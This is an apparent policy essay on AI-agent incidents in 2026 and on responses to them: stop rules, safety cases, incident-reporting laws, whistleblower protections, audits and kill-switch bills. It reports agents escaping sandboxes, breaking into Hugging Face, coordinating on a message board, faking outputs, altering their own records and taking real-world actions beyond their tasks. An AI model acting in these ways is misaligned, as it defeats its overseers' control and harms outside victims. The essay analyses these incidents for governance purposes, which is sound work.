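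OpenAI's description of the break-in as a rare combination of events sounds like Perrow's theory. But even when each possible chain of events is unlikely, an accident of some kind may not be. Suppose there are 100 independent ways out of a test environment, and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to an escape in a given year. Nobody could predict which one an agent would use, but the chance of at least one escape that year would be about 9.5%.

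Perrow is right that people often cannot predict the exact accident. That is a fair defence for a technician who failed to predict an attack on Hugging Face, but a poor one for connecting thousands of hacking agents to one shared server after some of them had already taken control of it. Perrow's theory fits WannaCry even less well, because the worm used a single known flaw that already had a patch.

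### Competition between developers

Competition makes a precaution more expensive for a company that takes it alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay would cost an AI company $100 million if its competitors carried on, but only $20 million if they delayed too. Suppose also that the delay would reduce the company's expected losses from a security failure by $50 million. Each company would refuse to delay on its own but would gain from a joint delay. A manager who refuses to delay alone may still be sincere in saying that the industry should slow down.

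Anderson argued in 2001 that software markets often reward the first company to attract many customers, so it can be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The schedule that OpenAI's executives reportedly defended, and the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular had for its tests, are evidence of the same pressure to release early in AI. A similar argument arises between countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

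Competition is only part of the explanation. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, yet it kept a risky test setting for too long. The dispute at Pirbright was between a landlord and a tenant, not between competitors. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not for sale. Competition probably influenced OpenAI's long-term choices about staff, monitoring and deadlines more than it influenced the advice of 27 June.

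### Whether alarm about AI became acceptable

Even people who believe a warning may hesitate to act if they fear looking foolish. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, could be catastrophic. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that no event before AGI arrives would make it socially safe for everyone to act on the danger.

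In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three ordinary students sat together, only three of the eight groups reported it. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, about 98% of groups would have done so.

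Yudkowsky thought each student looked at the others, saw calm faces, and did not want to be the one who panicked. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, because most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thought people would always be able to dispute the signs of approaching AGI, as they could with the smoke. He expected experts to be little help, noting that Wilbur Wright had thought powered flight was 50 years away only two years before he helped to achieve it.

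Grace (2021), an AI researcher, disputed the importance of such an alarm. She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that societies usually respond to danger more gradually, as evidence accumulates, the argument grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Many governments' slow response to COVID-19 is some evidence against relying on this process, since waiting for agreement can use up most of the lead time.

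The months after July 2026 partly tested both views. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an exit poll from November's congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

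These figures don't show how much the break-in changed people's minds, because voters were also worried about jobs and about data centres near their homes. But when most of the country is somewhat alarmed about AI, people have little reason to feel embarrassed about saying that they are too. On this point, the gradual process Grace describes fits the autumn better than Yudkowsky's essay does.

Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence would stay open to dispute has held up better. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll in that article found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The AI industry also disagreed about what the break-in meant. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo,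 2026) reports that many safety advocates took it as a sign that attacks would get worse once open-weight models caught up. But within a week of OpenAI's announcement, many of the largest technology companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models.

Even when alarm was acceptable, it did not quickly lead to a law. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and continued opposition from Trump. By then, the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In December, supporters of regulation were waiting for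 the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Unlike a student in the smoke-filled room, who could leave easily and without anyone's permission, lawmakers have to agree on who should bear a large burden, and the president can veto what they pass. By the autumn of 2026, many people had noticed and understood the warning about AI, but the American response had stopped at the stage of deciding what to do.

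### What is different about AI

The specific warnings about agents came only 4 to 46 days before the harm, compared with at least 13 months for Microsoft's login software and about three years at Pirbright. WannaCry shows that such short lead times aren't unique to AI, but they particularly disadvantage organisations that make decisions slowly. A safety committee that met every three months would have had only about an even chance of meeting in the 46 days before the Hugging Face intrusion.

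AI agents also search for gaps, which a virus in a drain does not. Anderson's 2001 paper includes a calculation that shows why this matters. He imagined a large program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Someone who spends 1,000 hours a year looking will find about one of them. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

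If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's second message board, searched the same program around the clock for a week, each working at the speed of Anderson's tester, they would find about 200 flaws. If 1% of flaws matter for security, as Anderson suggested, two of these could offer a way in or out. The lone attacker would need about a century to find one. Defenders can use agents too, but they have to find and repair every dangerous flaw, while an escaping agent needs only one. Removing a connection is therefore more reliable than trying to repair every flaw behind it.

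Developers can make their agents less inclined to search for a way out, which nobody could do with a virus. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Even then, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could still see escapes. Unlike the O-rings, agents can also tamper with the evidence that a warning depends on, as OpenAI's did with their own records.

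Another difference is that people can copy a model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and even a private one can be hard to track down. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down and locked away the family of models behind the break-in, but it found another version still in use on 29 July.

Finally, the people who build AI issue many of the warnings about it. At Microsoft, Pirbright and Morton Thiokol, the warnings came from employees who needed someone else's approval to act, whereas AI chief executives can act on their own warnings, at least inside their own companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He and other AI leaders have since said that governments could play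 a crucial role in supervising the technology, but how much oversight these leaders would accept is unclear.

Some of these warnings have been quite specific. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that a researcher had asked an early version of Mythos to escape from a sandbox and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and worked out a way to get broad internet access, as Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* recounts. Other developers could have used this report to check their own sandboxes, although it did not identify OpenAI's faulty server.

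A developer's warning about its own product is hard to judge because it also advertises how powerful the product is. Critics can dismiss it as marketing or as an attempt to get rules that hurt smaller competitors. A warning deserves more trust when it goes against the developer's commercial interest. One sign of this is that the developer gives something up, as Anthropic did when it limited the release of Mythos and OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

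## What companies, laws and investigators can change

An executive who sincerely promises caution may think differently when a launch is near. Companies can guard against this by deciding in advance what will make them stop, and governments can pass laws that outsiders enforce. By December 2026, OpenAI had rewritten its procedure for alerts, California, New York and Illinois had laws on advanced AI, and American federal agencies had published guidance on agents that escape their tests. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but the known cases give some idea of what each would have changed.

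### Stopping a test

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as when an agent breaks through a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

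This rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff on call correctly traced the network scanning to ExploitGym and then advised letting the run continue. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was accurate. The rule would also have saved time on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If they had met both 30-minute targets, they would have taken about an hour.

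However, both of those alerts came from ordinary security tools, whereas OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring agents' reasoning. It is unclear whether a report of network scanning would trigger the rule. OpenAI also doesn't say what happens if a team ignores it.

False alarms could gradually weaken the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test produces ten severe alerts a week, staff clear eight of them in time, and each of the other two stops the test for four hours. The test loses 8 of the week's 168 hours, about 5%. If a more sensitive monitor produced 100 alerts and staff cleared the same share, the test would lose 80 hours, nearly half the week, and researchers would want to reclassify many alerts as less severe. The company could then keep the rule while rarely pausing a test. Outsiders could see this if OpenAI published how many severe alerts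 it receives, how many its staff clear in time and how often it pauses tests.

Half an hour may also be too long. Participants at a workshop organised by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

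Somebody also needs clear authority to use a stop rule. In August OpenAI was still planning to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The 7 July restart shows why restart approval matters, since the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' message board. A sensible rule would let any responder stop a test, but allow only a senior person to restart it, after reading everything the responders had found. Letting junior staff stop tests will cause some unnecessary pauses, but the wasted computing time is a smaller harm than the break-in at another company that resulted from the mistaken July restart.

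### Permission to start

Some dangerous industries require a safety case before work begins. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough in a particular setting. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The American state laws on AI rely more on published safety plans and on reports made when a model is released, so a company can train and test a model before any outsider sees an argument that the test is safe.

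The nearest American equivalent is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to assess the risks before each training run or test, and to begin only when leadership is satisfied. They also advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and limits on network connections work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

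A safety case would probably have helped most with Irregular's tests, because somebody would have had to show that the machines were offline. AISI would have had to explain why open internet access was still acceptable for much stronger models. A safety case would have helped OpenAI less at first, because in April its engineers could have honestly argued that the package server kept agents away from the internet.

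People can complete a safety case without properly checking whether the system is safe. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company could make the same mistake, but a sandbox is easier to test than an old aircraft. The federal practices recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, and a safety case that includes the results is harder to fake than one that only describes the controls.

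Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Serious arguments support the change. A careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it, and a promise that a company would not keep does little good. But the new policy removes the commitment when competitors are close, which is when managers are under the most pressure to skip precautions. Neither version would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, because Anthropic did not know that a safeguard was missing.

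### Protecting people who speak up

The OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about weak monitoring had already reached people who could act. When that failed, they could have told someone outside the company, at some risk to their careers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) reduces that risk for some people. Since 1 January 2026, it has forbidden developers of the largest models to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risks.

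Employees can sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

These terms leave out some of the people most likely to see a problem. An engineer who works on ordinary products and notices a strange file on a server may not be a covered employee. Late changes to the bill also removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. An engineer at a testing company like Irregular who discovered that a client's test was online would therefore have had no protection under this part of the law. Other laws protect employees who report crimes and other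 violations, but poor monitoring may not break any law.

Companies can reasonably worry about employees revealing trade secrets, though reporting a danger to a state official need not make it public. A bigger limitation is that protecting whistleblowers does not require anyone to act on their warnings. Andrew Harris raised his concerns at Microsoft for years without finding a manager who would act on them. A whistleblower law is most useful when an outside body can investigate a complaint and order a repair. Defra had that power at Pirbright and had already received a letter about the drains.

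### What developers must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

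State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording suggests this was because nobody died or was injured. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), does include a model evading its developer's control, but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

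It is less clear whether the law covers the agents' deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked a command's output in more than 7% of the records they studied. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law covers deception only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, so the exemption may not apply.

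Shortly before passing the bill, legislators narrowed it by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. This spares the state many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

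Other governments have set or proposed different deadlines. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a 72-hour deadline. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days and would explicitly cover attempts to evade human oversight (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

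| Rule | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Incidents during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | In force since January 2026 | Only above a high threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Unclear, with a high threshold |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Takes effect in January 2027; many duties start in 2028 | Unclear |
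| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force; the code is voluntary | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in |
| US federal practices | None | Voluntary | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Proposed | Yes, if a model tries to evade oversight |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had an even higher threshold when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. As signed, it defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which notes that legislators had already agreed to amend other parts of the law.

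The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice gives them two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. But the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, found gaps in both the EU rules and those of American states. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

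### Deadlines and the people who need to know

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not speed up the discovery. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic noticed 72 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the delay after that by a few days at most. SB 53 also does not define "discover", so a company might argue that it has discovered an incident only when it finishes investigating.

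The Medicare break-in better shows what a deadline can do. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But even if SB 53 had covered the incident, it would have required OpenAI to tell an office in California, not the agency whose server still had the flaw. A reporting law that aims to protect victims should require developers to tell them directly.

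In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a similar complaint about the federal practices. He counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. The federal advice is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but none of the victims was doing so at the time. He recommends that potential victims keep their own activity logs out of agents' reach. His company sells security services, but the advice is sound, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records.

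Reports also have to reach other developers. California's emergency office will publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises incident reports. In July, Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI announced what had happened. An anonymous summary several months later would have been much less useful.

Most of these laws also apply to only a few developers. SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law therefore leaves out Cline, whose issue-sorting agent gave outsiders a way to tamper with the company's software. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend to open models and deployed agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that a worm could use freely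 available models to change its strategy as it spreads.

Serious harm can come from small organisations, but people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If, for illustration, there were 300,000 and one in a hundred led to a report each year, an office would receive 3,000 reports a year, or nearly 60 a week. The office could manage that, but it would probably need more staff if the rate were ten times higher. Asking small organisations to report only actual harm to outsiders would keep the number down.

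### Near misses and honest reports

The federal practices define incidents more broadly than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a control incident. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. California would have had no obvious reason to require a report, but another developer could learn from the incident that an agent may replace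 a broken test page with the real one.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. This makes sense for researchers who study why agents break rules by themselves, but it is less helpful to victims, who suffer the same damage either way. Companies therefore need another route for reporting attacks like EchoLeak.

Under the definition, what OpenAI observed in late May would have counted as a control incident, because agents had reached the internet through the server. The practices, which are voluntary, would have encouraged OpenAI to preserve the evidence, find the cause and share what it learned with NIST and the NSA. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process. Neither step created a penalty for failing to disclose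 an incident.

An honest report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which precautions were missing. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

A safe harbour for companies that report failures could let a careless company avoid paying its victims by confessing. To prevent this, the law could protect only the report, so that victims could still sue and prove their case with other evidence, such as the company's logs. The American law that protected good-faith sharing of information about the year 2000 date flaw left companies responsible for fixing it. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly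 report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, which is good evidence that protection encourages reporting, but weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevents.

### Independent investigation

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluation group METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. An OpenAI team first saw the message board in the month the report came out, so OpenAI had outside evidence of such behaviour as well as its own.

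In July METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. To test a suspected cause, they could remove some of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

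The investigation by METR and Redwood Research was much narrower. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 agent records, including the agents' reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. The inquiry therefore did not cover the points where the response to the warnings stopped: the message board of May, the advice of 27 June and most of the decisions before the restart.

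Companies have good reasons to limit investigators' access. Training data and unreleased models are valuable, and letting an investigator run a dangerous model creates another way for someone to steal it. METR also accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Investigators could reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's premises, and limit the delay by publishing basic facts first. OpenAI's dated records of alerts and decisions would have been less sensitive than its training data, and would have resolved many of the open questions about June.

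GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that EU rules don't require them. Unless the law requires an investigation, investigators depend on the company they are investigating for permission and access.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021, could have done some of this work in the United States. Its members came from government and private companies. It could publish findings and recommendations but could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

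Even with these limited powers, the board had some effect: Microsoft corrected its mistaken account of the stolen signing key only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. But because the board relied on voluntary cooperation and chose which cases to review, it could miss the most embarrassing ones. Under the order that created it, the board was supposed to start with the SolarWinds campaign, but it never published a review of that. Such a review might have uncovered Harris's warnings years before ProPublica did.

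Air-accident investigators have more independence. America's National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony, but it does not regulate airlines or punish them. Litigants cannot use its formal accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board usually publishes basic facts within about a month and an explanation of the cause a year or more later. A similar body for AI could have asked the staff on call on 27 June what they knew, without asking them to accept blame.

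AI incidents can be harder to investigate than aircraft crashes. People notice a crash, but a developer may not know for months that an AI agent has broken into a computer system. The developer also holds almost all the evidence, and agents may have altered some of it. Investigators of AI incidents would therefore need rules on what records companies must keep, which GovAI also recommends. Flying has become much safer during decades of independent investigations, but better engines, training and navigation contributed too, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the investigations.

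Anthropic and OpenAI made a different promise in September 2026, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator with access to security alerts might have learned about the first message board in May and told the leaders who later approved the restart. Finished test results alone would not have revealed the board. The promise's value depends on whether evaluators get access to such alerts and can publish criticism without the company's approval.

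### Audits, fines and liability

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflict of interest. It will check whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report. California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, but in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more laws that set standards for AI audits and create a register of auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

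A yearly audit is too slow to catch an agent that escapes in 46 days. It could still find lasting weaknesses, such as a missing monitor or confusion between a developer and its testing company over which of them should disconnect the internet. Auditors got company directors to act on the Y2K computer problem by asking hard questions before 2000, although nobody doubted that the date would arrive.

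It will be hard to find auditors who are expert and independent, because few people understand these systems and AI companies want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, illustrates how small the field is. Of its 13 writers, one has since joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently.

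The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the heavier duties, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, about a week's revenue. Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Such fines may persuade a company to file a report that costs it little, but they would hardly matter to a company choosing between a fine and a month's delay to a major product. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more.

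European law puts more of the cost of faulty products on their makers. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide security updates, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

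The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness that an attacker could exploit, which would have made it harder for Microsoft to dismiss Harris's discovery. But the duty to report begins only when a vulnerability is being actively exploited, so the act might not have required a warning in 2017. It also excludes most medical devices, which have their own regulations, so it wouldn't have fixed the problem of hospital scanners running Windows XP. Software makers argue that such duties are expensive for small companies. An exemption for open-source software that nobody supplies commercially partly addresses this concern.

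The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was careless. It would help a patient harmed by faulty medical software, or someone whose AI agent destroyed her family photographs. It would do little for most victims in the AI cases, because only individuals can claim. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and because the research model that led the attack on it had never reached the market.

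Mandatory insurance could make precautions financially worthwhile even for a company that expects others to bear the losses. The laboratory in the earlier example refused a $2 million pause because it would bear only a tenth of a $500 million loss. If the law required it to insure the whole loss, a fair premium at a 1% risk would be $5 million. A pause that halved the risk would then cut the premium by $2.5 million, which is more than the pause would cost.

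This works only if the insurer can tell a safe laboratory from a dangerous one. Hoefer suggests that incident reports would help insurers learn which controls reduce risk. Until then, an insurer might charge both laboratories about the same, so neither would gain by pausing. An insurer may also be unwilling or unable to cover the losses if a widely used model causes them at thousands of customers at once.

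American authorities have also begun investigating the AI companies. After Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide inquiry in September, and Senator Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators may obtain documents that METR and Redwood could not see, including the employees' emails. But these inquiries can lead to penalties, so the people who know most about a mistake have good reason not to talk about it freely.

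The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is less strict. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already has a board committee that oversees safety and security, so the outside auditor may be more useful than the committee.

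### A government shutdown order

In 2024, California nearly required AI developers to build kill switches, but Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would discourage innovation. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a federal version, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to limit or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

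Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers for a government order, which include a system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate, so the government might first require the company to disable one ability or restrict access. The company would carry out the order, and officials could then inspect its systems to confirm that it had complied. A company that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

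The bill is poorly suited to the incident that prompted it. According to Anadolu, it would cover a company only if the company offered the system to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

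Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against an intrusion. He also fears that companies would treat meeting the government's requirements as sufficient for safety. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it is unclear who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it would be justified.

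Thierer's first objection is convincing for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until 20 July and began cutting them off that day, so an order could not have come sooner. An order would matter more if a company knew about a danger and refused to stop. A graduated order answers part of Frazier's concern. The fear of a minimum standard is less convincing here, because several developers had not met even the minimum of monitoring their own tests.

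WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another proposal before Congress, the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the shutdown bill, it could apply to a model before its release. But any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.
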